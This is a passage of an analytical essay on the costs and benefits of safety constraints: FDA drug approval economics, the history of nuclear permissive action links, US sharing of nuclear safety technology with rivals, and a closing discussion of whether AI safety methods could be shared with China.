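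At the hearings, the FDA objected that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already allowed for this. Its stronger objection was that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed the same, but Peltzman said that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant decline. Nelson's objection was more serious. Peltzman's calculation relied on sales to show whether drugs were worth having, and experts believed that doctors prescribed some popular drugs far too often. If so, steady sales don't prove that a drug works.

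Grabowski and colleagues identified a different weakness, in the forecast itself. The shortfall includes the effects of any change in the 1960s that the model left out. Companies may already have found the easier drugs. Thalidomide may have made them and their customers more cautious, regardless of the law. Better methods of detecting harm had also made testing more expensive, and careful companies might have adopted those methods voluntarily.

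### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues chose Britain for comparison because these other changes had happened there without the American law. British companies had access to the same science and had been more directly affected by thalidomide. Britain began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963, but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971.

They measured how many new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million dollars of research. In Britain the number fell from 0.408 in 1960–61 to 0.144 in 1966–70, nearly threefold. In the United States it fell from 0.232 to 0.039, almost sixfold. If the American number would have fallen by the same proportion as Britain's without the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of discovering and introducing a new drug. More careful calculations gave a factor of between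 1.8 and 2.3, or more than a third of the total increase in cost over the decade.

Much of Peltzman's shortfall therefore probably had other causes, but a doubling is still a very large effect. Grabowski and colleagues also tried to keep their estimate conservative. British companies wanted to sell in America, so the American law would have raised their costs too, and the comparison attributes that increase to causes other than regulation. After Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, its research productivity fell faster than America's. The comparison's main weakness is its short baseline. The British figures cover only two years before the American law changed, so the result could be distorted if those years were unusually good or bad.

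The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell made a different comparison with Britain, looking at individual drugs. He found that many useful medicines had reached British patients first, and concluded that America had lost more than it gained from its greater caution. This evidence changed minds at the FDA, which had approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972. According to Seidman, staff blamed the lack of approvals partly on one official who could block them and who thought there were already enough drugs on the market. By 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly. Some of the loss had evidently come from how the FDA applied the law, and the agency could reduce it without giving up the requirement to prove that drugs worked.

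### What happened when the rules became lighter

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2022) examines cases in which regulators relaxed their requirements. After a 2017 law lowered barriers to making generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper copies reduce the reward for inventing the original, but Mulligan found that the gains from competition outweighed this loss. He estimated very large benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020. Mulligan also notes that while people wait for the FDA to approve a treatment, many use substitutes that it doesn't regulate, which may be neither safe nor effective.

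Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence, which costs the company $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices need only show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most makers of Class I devices only have to register. The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lower class, and Rogers compared these types with similar devices whose class had not changed.

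When devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 140 to 315 percent relative to the comparison groups. Smaller and less experienced companies accounted for the largest gains. But these increases started from small numbers. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, notes that in an earlier version of the study new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5.

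Serious injuries and malfunctions did not increase significantly after these changes, and they declined for devices that moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers's explanation is that companies could defend themselves in court by showing they had satisfied the FDA, and that losing this defence gave them more reason to prevent injuries themselves. This is consistent with the safety gains appearing mainly among large companies, because a small company can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt. Fiedler considered the safety results somewhat noisy, at least for the devices leaving Class III.

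Contact lenses and ventilator tubing had been in use for years before the FDA relaxed its rules, so doctors already knew how they tended to fail. Nobody knows this about a new drug. The study is good evidence that a constraint can stop being useful once a product is mature, but much weaker evidence for dropping trials of new drugs.

### How a gatekeeper can increase sales

Approval is an expense with some safety benefits, but it may also help companies sell drugs. Patients can't judge a drug by looking at it, and their doctors see too few cases to learn much from experience. Buyers who can't tell good drugs from bad ones have reason to distrust them all. A regulator could make people more willing to buy by keeping out the worst drugs and making companies publish evidence about the rest.

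Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A company knows more about its product's quality than the regulator does, but is still uncertain. It can run up to two experiments, each of which costs money and publicly succeeds or fails. It then submits the product or gives up. The regulator applies a higher standard than the company would choose for itself, and can refuse approval.

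Suppose, using invented numbers, that past evidence on a strong product amounts to 4 successes in 10 tries, and on a weak one to 3 in 10. The regulator requires an expected success rate of at least 0.41, so neither can pass without further testing. The strong product passes after one successful experiment, which raises its rate to 5 in 11, or 0.45. One success raises the weak product's rate only to 4 in 11, or 0.36, so it needs a second to pass, at 5 in 12, or just under 0.42.

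The regulator sees the experiments but can't tell whether the product is good or weak. If it approved every product that had passed one experiment, companies with weak products would apply as soon as they passed one by luck. In some versions of the model, it therefore rejects some of these early applications, which makes applying early less attractive to these companies. It still approves some weak products and rejects some good ones.

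Without the regulator's veto, the company would accept a lower standard and so run fewer experiments. The veto therefore produces information that the market alone would not. In the second half of the model, consumers try the approved products one at a time and switch when another looks better. Approval makes the range of quality less uncertain, so consumers are more willing to start using the products and to switch to better ones. This holds even if approval does little to raise average quality, and even if consumers don't mind risk.

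The model has only one company at the approval stage, treats prices as set outside it, and leaves out some of the costs of regulation. Carpenter and colleagues say that the model does not by itself justify creating an FDA. It shows that confidence could offset some of the cost, but not how much.

Evidence from the 1960s does not suggest that stricter testing made buyers more eager to adopt new drugs. Peltzman found that initial demand for new drugs was lower after the 1962 law, when greater confidence should have raised it. He blamed the restrictions on advertising claims, though fear after thalidomide could have had the same effect. A rough comparison using figures from Grabowski and colleagues also shows no increase. The 233 new chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 took 20 percent of American prescription drug sales, or about 0.09 percent each. The 76 introduced in 1967–71 took 5.5 percent,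 or about 0.07 percent each. Confidence may have grown more slowly, or it may have increased sales of old and new drugs alike, which these figures could not show.

If confidence spreads to every approved drug, it reduces the industry's absolute loss without giving any approved seller an advantage over another. It puts sellers of unapproved treatments at a disadvantage.

### Large firms and early entrants

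Requiring approval does change the competitive balance among the companies subject to it. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that the 1962 law had reduced innovation more among small firms than large ones. Mary Olson found that, among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, the FDA acted faster on applications from companies with more employees, more research spending and more previous applications.

The economist George Stigler would have taken this as a sign of capture, meaning that the big companies had got the regulator to serve their interests. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows that an honest regulator could produce the same pattern. In the paper's model, the FDA wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation and be hard to undo, so the agency collects evidence until waiting is no longer worthwhile. It has less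 left to learn about a company that applies often, so it decides sooner. This helps a familiar company even if its safety record is worse than average.

The first drug for a disease is also approved faster, because patients with no treatment press the agency to act. Once they have one, the pressure eases, and a later drug waits longer even if it is known to be better. Large companies are often first, and they can also withstand delays more easily. A year's delay to one product might be a minor setback for a company with fifty others but put a start-up with only one out of business.

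Small companies can therefore suffer a competitive loss even when a rule applies equally to everyone and the regulator enforces it fairly. Rogers found that small device makers responded most when the FDA relaxed its requirements, which supports this. Large companies still pay for the trials, but they recover some of the money because they face less competition.

### Who lost ground to whom

The absolute loss to the industry as a whole looks severe. Grabowski and colleagues cite David Schwartzman's estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. The later return was well below what manufacturers in general were earning, though regulation was only one cause of the fall.

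Compulsory trials gave foreign companies no advantage inside the United States, because they had to pass the same test. They may even have had a harder time, since the FDA was historically unwilling to accept foreign trials as proof and expected companies to run the necessary ones in America. British companies often licensed their drugs to American firms rather than run those trials themselves. Companies with established bestsellers also gained some protection from new competition when new products took 5.5 percent of the market instead of 20.

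American companies also did not have to leave foreign markets to their rivals. Before 1962 they had usually launched a drug at home first. Afterwards they increasingly launched in Britain first, or only there, though legal restrictions on exporting drugs still under FDA review slowed the change. The law applied to where a drug was sold, not to the seller's nationality, so an American company could use Britain's easier rules just as a British one could. American patients, however, had to wait for drugs that people in Britain were already taking.

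The American market was also too valuable to give up. In terms of the earlier test, a company that refused to run the trials would have saved a large *c* but incurred an even larger *p*. This explains how the industry could lose so much to regulation without any company losing the American market to an unregulated competitor.

### Trials in China

A rule about who may sell drugs in America has less influence over where companies invent and first test them. In 2015 China began reforming its drug regulation, bringing its rules closer to the FDA's and recruiting American experts to help. According to Asterisk, the Chinese share of the world's drug licensing deals, in which one company buys the right to develop or sell another's drug, then grew from almost zero to 26 percent.

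*China's biotech boom* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies and institutions registered 5,215 drug trials in China in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. About 3,000 of these tested new drugs, and the rest checked that generic copies behaved like the originals. Chinese sponsors started or paid for 93 percent of the total. So the boom comes mostly from Chinese companies producing more drug candidates of their own, rather than from Western companies moving their trials to a more lenient country. Western companies are buying these candidates.

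Chinese drugs attract buyers partly because they reach human trials quickly. Gardner (2026), in *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research*, reports that a Chinese company can begin human trials within 18 months of discovering a molecule, and also credits heavy government investment. A Chinese company may therefore have results from patients to show a buyer before an American start-up with a similar molecule does. The FDA's power to refuse approval does not help the start-up here, because whoever buys the Chinese drug can still take it through the later trials and sell it in America.

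China is a poor example of a rival free of such rules, though. Its reforms aimed to make drug reviews more rigorous as well as faster, and a company that wants American customers still has to satisfy the FDA. In 2022 the agency refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from Innovent and Eli Lilly, because the main trial had taken place only in China. It wanted evidence that the results applied to American patients. Countries compete mainly over the early stages of development, which a company can carry out where it chooses, and much less over the final proof of safety and effectiveness.

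The American response has also concentrated on those early stages. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published a blueprint for making trials easier to start, and began examining whether companies could legally pay stipends to participants. In September the FDA launched a pilot programme to speed up its decisions on early trials, citing competition from China (Pkhakadze, 2026, *FDA launches pilot programme to accelerate early-stage clinical trials amid global competition*). The same month China released a plan for its drug industry up to 2030, which aims to build companies on a par with the Western giants rather than merely license drugs to them, according to Owens and Bettelheim (2026, *HHS seeks to speed up clinical trials*). In November the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the American industry's main lobby, responded with seven proposals, including a White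 House office for biotechnology (Wu, 2026, *BIO unveils plan for US to remain biotech's 'global leader'*).

Some of this could make trials cheaper without making them more dangerous, just as the FDA sped up its reviews without adding danger. Asterisk's reviewer says that the old drug lag has disappeared and that the FDA has been the world's fastest drug regulator in recent years. The agency achieved this largely by charging companies fees and hiring more staff, and its headcount more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. It has since lost an estimated 15 percent of its employees to cuts, along with many of its most experienced leaders. With fewer people to read applications, the FDA can decide faster only by examining each one less closely.

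## Why did the US military accept locks on its nuclear weapons?

When the Kennedy administration began planning in 1961 to put coded locks on American nuclear weapons, nobody could require the Soviet Union to do the same, whereas the FDA can require foreign drug companies to follow its rules. If the locks delayed the weapons or made them fail, the Soviet Union would benefit. American generals objected on roughly these grounds. They lost the argument over weapons in Europe, but Minuteman missiles had no working lock until 1977, and some submarines had none until 1997.

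### Always and never

A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack needs them always to work when it gives the order and never to work otherwise. In this always/never dilemma, most steps towards one goal make the other harder to reach. Soldiers who can fire a weapon within seconds will almost certainly manage it when ordered, but a soldier who has gone mad could also fire it without an order. Requiring a code from headquarters stops that soldier, but it also prevents the others from firing if an attack has destroyed the headquarters.

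In 1948 President Harry Truman insisted that the decision to use nuclear weapons stay with him, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to make it. The weapons then had no locks, so whoever held one could detonate it, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of launch authority from the Federation of American Scientists. Dwight Eisenhower feared that an attack might come before commanders could reach the White House, so he let some of them use nuclear weapons without asking him, first against bombers attacking American territory and later against other major attacks. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned the new president that a commander who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

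A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. With an early version, two custodians connected a portable decoder to the weapon and entered a four-digit code. Each knew only half of it. The switch inside then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open. Later versions use longer codes and shut down after too many wrong entries.

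A permissive action link (PAL) lets someone have a weapon without being able to use it. For example, an ally can keep a bomb on its own airfield while an American headquarters keeps the code. The lock does not protect against a terrible decision by an official who has the code, and engineers rely on other devices to prevent a detonation in a fire or a plane crash.

### An inspection in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed hundreds of nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. US law required Americans to keep possession of them until war broke out. That winter, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, toured 15 installations in eight countries to see how this arrangement worked.

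On a runway in Germany or Turkey (accounts differ), the committee found an allied aircraft loaded with live nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without American permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

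At a closed hearing, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), chairman Chet Holifield recalled that the Americans had kept only "token custody" of the weapons. He had worried about sabotage and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. Agnew had suggested an electronic lock with the master control in American hands. The laboratories started work soon after the trip, and in the spring of 1961 Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, showed Congress a prototype. It was first called a "prescribed action link", but officials changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping the military would accept it more readily.

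Kennedy gave the military a stronger reason to accept the locks. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, he and Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for installing the locks were under way.

### What the generals feared

All the services opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not believe that any one device could "increase both safety and readiness", and they put readiness first. A paper they wrote in 1961 concluded that the existing custody and control arrangements needed no changes. According to OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of the archive's notes, the paper alarmed John Pender, a State Department official. Its tone made him feel that units in the field meant to use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

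General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained the practical objection at Holifield's hearing. Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its lines, American troops might be left with weapons they could not fire. Lemnitzer warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a lock that engineers had hurried into service. His worry about communications was reasonable, because Holifield's committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

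The locks also took power from commanders. The president already had formal authority over the use of nuclear weapons, but a general with unlocked weapons could act without him. The locks prevented that by requiring a code. Some officers considered the change an improvement. Horace Wade, a general who had served under Thomas Power at Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry that Power was unstable and had the means to launch the bomber and missile force.

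Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, reviewed the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. Blair (2014) concluded that the perceived need for usable weapons had overridden concern for their safety, and that secrecy had hidden the danger even from presidents. Lemnitzer's argument has more merit than Blair's criticism suggests, because an enemy who believes that one strike on a headquarters will disable hundreds of weapons has a reason to strike first.

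### National Security Action Memorandum 160

On May 29, 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him an assessment of the available locks. The assessment is attached to the presidential order NSAM 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four aims that a lock could serve, each technically harder than the last.

| Aim | Wiesner's judgement in 1962 |
|---|---|
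| Stop a single deranged person | Existing measures partly did this; the lock would probably be decisive |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside the scope of the review |
| Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat | The lock would certainly deter it |
| Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it | Not fully possible without a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock |

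Wiesner also estimated the cost of five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. The largest, at $23.4 million (roughly $245 million today), covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. Kennedy chose the largest on June 6. Its cost was small for a programme of this kind. Even divided among only the 1,580 or so warheads then intended for allied forces, it came to less than $15,000 per warhead.

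The generals cared more about readiness than money. Wiesner's answer was that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and that any headquarters that could send an order to fire could send a code with it. A unit that would have waited for the order therefore lost very little, and the lock mainly constrained units that would have fired without an order. The exception was a commander with Eisenhower's advance permission to fire when out of contact, who would now need the code in advance too.

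Wiesner's last answer allowed for that case. Officials could keep the code at any level of command, and in an emergency they could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapon exactly as ready as it had been without the lock. This made the lock much easier to accept, but it also meant that a command could install the lock, hand out the code and carry on as before.

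### The price of dispersal

The benefit to the military was already visible by then. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on May 1 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the committee that Kennedy had agreed to resume sending weapons to allied forces. About 500 warheads had reached Europe before the halt, and the Pentagon had asked to send 1,000 more for aircraft, battlefield units and air defense. The roughly 1,580 warheads would be in position by July. Kennedy's conditions included giving top priority to PALs, starting with the Jupiters, and withholding weapons from Turkish strike aircraft for the time being.

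The promise of locks therefore helped persuade Kennedy to allow a deployment that he had refused for more than a year, although Gilpatric admitted that the warheads would go out before any locks were installed. Kennedy was also under other pressure to resume it. The United States had sold its allies the aircraft and missiles to carry these warheads, and Gilpatric felt that it could not refuse to supply the warheads themselves. Bundy feared that NATO would otherwise break up into separate national nuclear forces. Kennedy might eventually have allowed the deployment without any locks, though probably on a smaller scale or with stricter conditions.

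In the earlier test, *p* was zero because the Soviet Union faced no penalty for leaving its own weapons unlocked. The gain *g* alone therefore had to make up for all the drawbacks of the locks. Much of that gain was the president's permission to do what he had previously forbidden, much as FDA approval opens a market that the law otherwise keeps closed. The services would have gained less from the locks under a president who didn't mind the risk.

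Locks also let a commander spread weapons out further in a crisis, a gain that did not depend on Kennedy's permission. Weapons spread over many sites are harder for an enemy to destroy or capture in one blow, but each extra site is another place where somebody might seize them. Locks reduce that risk. This benefit persuaded some of the officers who had resisted locks.

No such bargain applied to weapons already in American hands, and even Holifield's committee, which had proposed the locks, opposed extending them to those weapons. Holifield told Lemnitzer that Kennedy's order had gone further than the committee expected. He saw no need for locks on American ships, because no ally could get at the weapons there and the locks might cause delay.

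### How long it took

The government cannot have finished fitting locks in Europe in September 1962, as some accounts say. At the hearing on September 18, Congress was still considering the administration's request for $23.3 million to develop and produce them, and Wiesner had estimated that the full programme would take until August 1964. The following March, the National Security Council was still trying to speed up the work with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Some locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiters in Turkey had none. The Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission.

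In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, discovered that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. The services took two more years to finish installing the PALs.

Even then many of the locks were primitive. People often claim that in 1981 about half of all American nuclear weapons had only mechanical locks. Others give that figure for American weapons in Europe alone, which is much more plausible, because the Navy had thousands of weapons at sea without PALs of any kind and the mechanical locks had begun as a stopgap for bombs and short-range missiles in Europe.

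Sources also disagree about whether the Navy had PALs, partly because they use the term for different things. Some naval weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had locks that crews activated only when the weapons came ashore. Missile submarines relied instead on procedures that involved several keys and much of the crew. A submarine is hard to reach by radio and foreign soldiers have no access to it, so a lock there would reduce readiness more than on a German airfield and prevent less misuse. According to Knight-Boyle, submarine crews were technically able to launch without contacting their commanders until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing a coded control device for Trident missiles. Writers who say the whole Navy had PALs by then are apparently counting this device, which seems to control the launch of the missile rather than the arming of the warhead.

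### Eight zeros

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that Strategic Air Command set the lock code on the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, to eight zeros, and that all the crews knew it. Blair served in a Minuteman launch centre in the early 1970s, where his checklist required him to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, believed that he had personally made sure the missiles had locks. When Blair told him about the code decades later, McNamara was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

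In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) disputed this, citing the Minuteman manuals. The manual in force in 1973 had the eight code switches set to zero "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The officer turned a switch to enable the missiles. This suggests that the zeros were the working code and not just a resting position. A step for inserting an unlock code first appeared in the manual of March 1978.

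The command's own history for 1977 is better evidence because it does not depend on Blair's memory. It describes a programme to end the launch centres' independent ability to launch "by removing the launch enable code" from them. New panels would enable the missiles only after the crew received a code in the launch order. Before then, crews evidently had everything they needed to launch in the room with them. The Air Force's denial could be true in the narrow sense that no one has fired a Minuteman in war, but it gave Congress the wrong impression. There is less support for Blair's belief that the command chose zeros deliberately because it worried more about a lock obstructing a wartime order than about an unauthorized launch. The manuals cannot confirm that motive.

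Strategic Air Command finally made the lock work to save money. It planned to have fewer launch officers, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers on a shift sleep. This weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other around nuclear weapons, and a real code on the lock made up for it. Blair had been pressing for working locks since 1974 as a defence against terrorists, but the command's history attributes the change to the need to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept". The command had treated the lock as a useless burden for 15 years and, like the forces in Europe, accepted it once it could get something in exchange.

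### Did the locks weaken deterrence?

No one has ever tried to fire a locked American weapon in a nuclear war, so we lack the most direct evidence of how reliable the locks would be. A rough calculation suggests that the locks in Europe could have failed quite often without leaving the allies worse armed. Suppose Kennedy would otherwise have held the total at 500 unlocked warheads instead of allowing 1,580 with locks. More than two-thirds of the locked warheads would have had to fail before fewer than 500 were usable. But this assumes the locks would fail independently. If one headquarters held all the codes, as Lemnitzer feared, a single Soviet missile might have made all the warheads unusable at once.

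The damage would still have been limited, because the warheads in Europe were a small part of what deterred the Soviet Union. Gilpatric told the committee that American forces based elsewhere already covered about 90 percent of Soviet targets.

This also makes the Cold War a poor test of the locks. The Soviet Union had most reason to fear the missiles in American silos, which had no working code until 1977, and the submarines, whose crews could launch without one until after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A Soviet planner who hoped to win by destroying the headquarters that held the codes would have had to expect retaliation from both. Deterrence survived with locks on only some weapons, and nobody tested whether it would have survived with locks on all of them at the height of the danger.

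Exercises would be a better guide. Observers could record how often codes reached the units in time, how often crews entered them correctly, and whether a lock ever added to the delay from the order itself. Most of what the military knows about this remains classified.

Public evidence suggests that tight control became less of a military disadvantage over time. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to prepare for war, and by 1957 it needed two hours. Radar and communications then improved, so a president could learn of an attack and reach the forces quickly, and had less reason to let commanders act alone. Lyndon Johnson restricted the advance permissions in 1968, and the last of them apparently ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually decided that "the risks outweighed the benefits".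 They could have kept the permissions if they had found that central control left the country unable to retaliate. The United States later offered to help other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, with similar locks.

Lemnitzer's worry has not gone away completely. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, points out that PALs and the other American safeguards mostly prevent unauthorized use before the president has authorized any. After a first limited strike, the danger of an unauthorized launch grows, and it is hard to give forces the flexibility they need in a war while keeping them under tight control. The locks have hardly hampered the military in peacetime, when a late code does no harm, but it is still unknown how much they would hamper it in a nuclear war.

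## Why would a state help its rival adopt a safety device?

If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without orders, the missile would have killed Americans, and the American reply would probably have killed Soviet citizens. Each government therefore had a reason to want locks on the other's weapons as well as its own. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an unauthorized launch by one side is 1 in 1,000 without locks and 1 in 5,000 with them, and that each country would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values if a launch happened. Locks then cut each country's expected loss from 1 unit a year to 0.2. The rival gains 0.8 units a year from locks on the other side's weapons, so it should be willing to give up something to get them installed.

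Many military constraints offer no such shared benefit. If a state limits the range of its missiles, the main beneficiary is a rival that keeps its long-range missiles, so neither state wants to go first. A lock protects the state that installs it as well as its rival, because leaders don't want their own officers starting a war. If locks do slow a weapon down, they also slow down a rival that has adopted them. In terms of the earlier test, both sides then bear *c*, so neither suffers a competitive loss.

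This reasoning applies to any rival with nuclear weapons, yet the United States has helped some of its rivals and refused others.

### Four American decisions

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain the difference in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), which examines when a state will share nuclear safety and security technology with a rival, given that both would benefit. He compared four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

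| Possible recipient | Years | Device | American decision | Working contact between weapons engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Shared | Little |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Shared | Extensive |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex devices | Withheld | Limited |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld | Very little |

The Americans could share a basic lock largely by describing it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the new locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Once Soviet engineers knew what the locks did and why the Americans wanted them, they could design their own without showing anyone a warhead.

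Complex devices are much harder to pass on. Engineers build them deep into a weapon's electronics, so that trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon. Doing this well depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down. The engineers giving advice may need to know how the recipient's warhead works, and their advice may reveal how their own locks resist an attack. Each side therefore risks exposing a weakness that the other might exploit.

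Ding found that complex devices pass only between engineers who already work together. They have learned how to explain things to each other and which subjects to avoid. American and Soviet weapons scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and an official exchange on warhead safety followed in 1994. Participants agreed on security rules beforehand and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques, which limited what anyone could give away by accident.

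The Chinese case is less clear-cut, because American and Chinese nuclear scientists also knew each other. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, describes their contacts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Harold Agnew, the physicist who had told the sentry in Europe to shoot the bomb, was running Los Alamos when a Chinese delegation visited in 1978. After leaving the laboratory, he became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He took rock samples with his hosts' permission and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. The rock around an underground explosion affects how strongly the explosion shakes the ground, so the samples could help Americans judge the size of Chinese tests from far away.

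These contacts do not refute Ding. The early visits Hecker describes were mostly about basic physics, fusion and energy, including solar and geothermal power. An official exchange between the weapons laboratories began only in 1994 and ended in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker rejects the common belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through such theft, and credits cooperation with improving the security of China's nuclear materials. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before any of these visits, which supports his account of the arsenal's origins but doesn't establish what China learned later.

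Four cases with a single donor can't isolate the effect of engineers' relationships. In the 1990s Russia was poor, and Washington badly wanted to keep Russian warheads from being stolen. China was a rising power suspected of spying, and Pakistan had only just tested a bomb. Those differences might have led to the same four decisions even if personal contacts had mattered little. The engineers' part of Ding's explanation is still plausible, because fitting a lock inside a warhead takes technical knowledge that goodwill between governments doesn't provide.

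### Reasons to refuse

A state may take more risks with a weapon once it is safer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recounts that American officials worried Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. If a lock cuts the risk from each weapon by four-fifths, but the owner responds by keeping more than five times as many weapons ready, the total risk rises.

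The United States had done something similar when the promise of locks helped persuade Kennedy to roughly triple the number of warheads for allied forces in Europe. If the danger rose in proportion to their number, the locks had to cut the risk from each warhead by about two-thirds just to offset the increase.

Helping Pakistan could also look like a reward for building the bomb. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognized nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons. Officials had to consider whether a lock counted as help, and what other governments would conclude if Pakistan received one. Agnew had little patience with these concerns and told the *New York Times* in 2007 that any country with the bomb should get help locking it. Refusing help leaves the weapons in place without the locks, so it makes sense only if it discourages other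 countries from building the bomb or avoids some other danger.

Sharing a lock's design could also help the recipient defeat the donor's own locks. A good coded lock can stay secure even if everyone knows how it works in principle, because the code is secret. But a thief with a stolen warhead could also try to cut around the lock, and knowing exactly where its parts were would help. This risk is a stronger argument against sharing detailed designs than against sharing the basic idea.

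A recipient may refuse a device because it fears sabotage. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Both governments wanted Pakistan's weapons never to go off without orders, but only Pakistan needed them always to work when ordered. Pakistan would have found it much easier to trust a device it had designed itself from a general explanation. The United States instead gave Pakistan equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles, which could help guard the weapons without being installed in them.

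### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, who later headed RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, suggested looking for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". This could be any safety technology that the United States would benefit from giving to a rival, not necessarily a coded lock. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, echoed the idea, though Matheny was one of its members.

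RAND's 2025 commentary accepts the motive. An accident with a Chinese AI system could harm Americans by spreading dangerous biotechnology, setting off a military crisis or damaging the world economy. But RAND doubts that the United States could share many technical methods without also making Chinese AI more capable. It gives three examples:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback**, which trains a system to give answers that people rate highly. It can instil freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology equally well.
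- **Evaluations**, which test what a system can do. A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could also help train it to carry them out.
- **Mechanistic interpretability**, which studies how a model works internally. In a few cases its discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of advanced chips.

Unlike a permissive action link, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, control over an AI system is often part of what makes the system useful. A company or an army can give more work to a model that reliably follows instructions. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which might let Chinese organizations drive faster and more dangerously. It worries about systems that are safe enough that an army would use them but unreliable enough to cause a crisis.

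Ding's distinction between simple and complex devices only partly fits these methods. Human feedback spreads easily, like the basic lock, because researchers published the technique years ago and a competent laboratory can apply it without foreign help. Unlike the lock, it also improves the product. Interpretability is closer to the complex device when a laboratory wants help with a particular model, because outside engineers would need to examine the model's internals, which are among its owner's most valuable secrets. Evaluations fall in between. A list of test questions is easy to copy, but drawing out everything a model can do takes practice, and a rival who sees the results learns where the model is weak.

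Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. That is a fair argument for keeping a new interpretability finding secret, but not for withholding methods already in the scientific literature.

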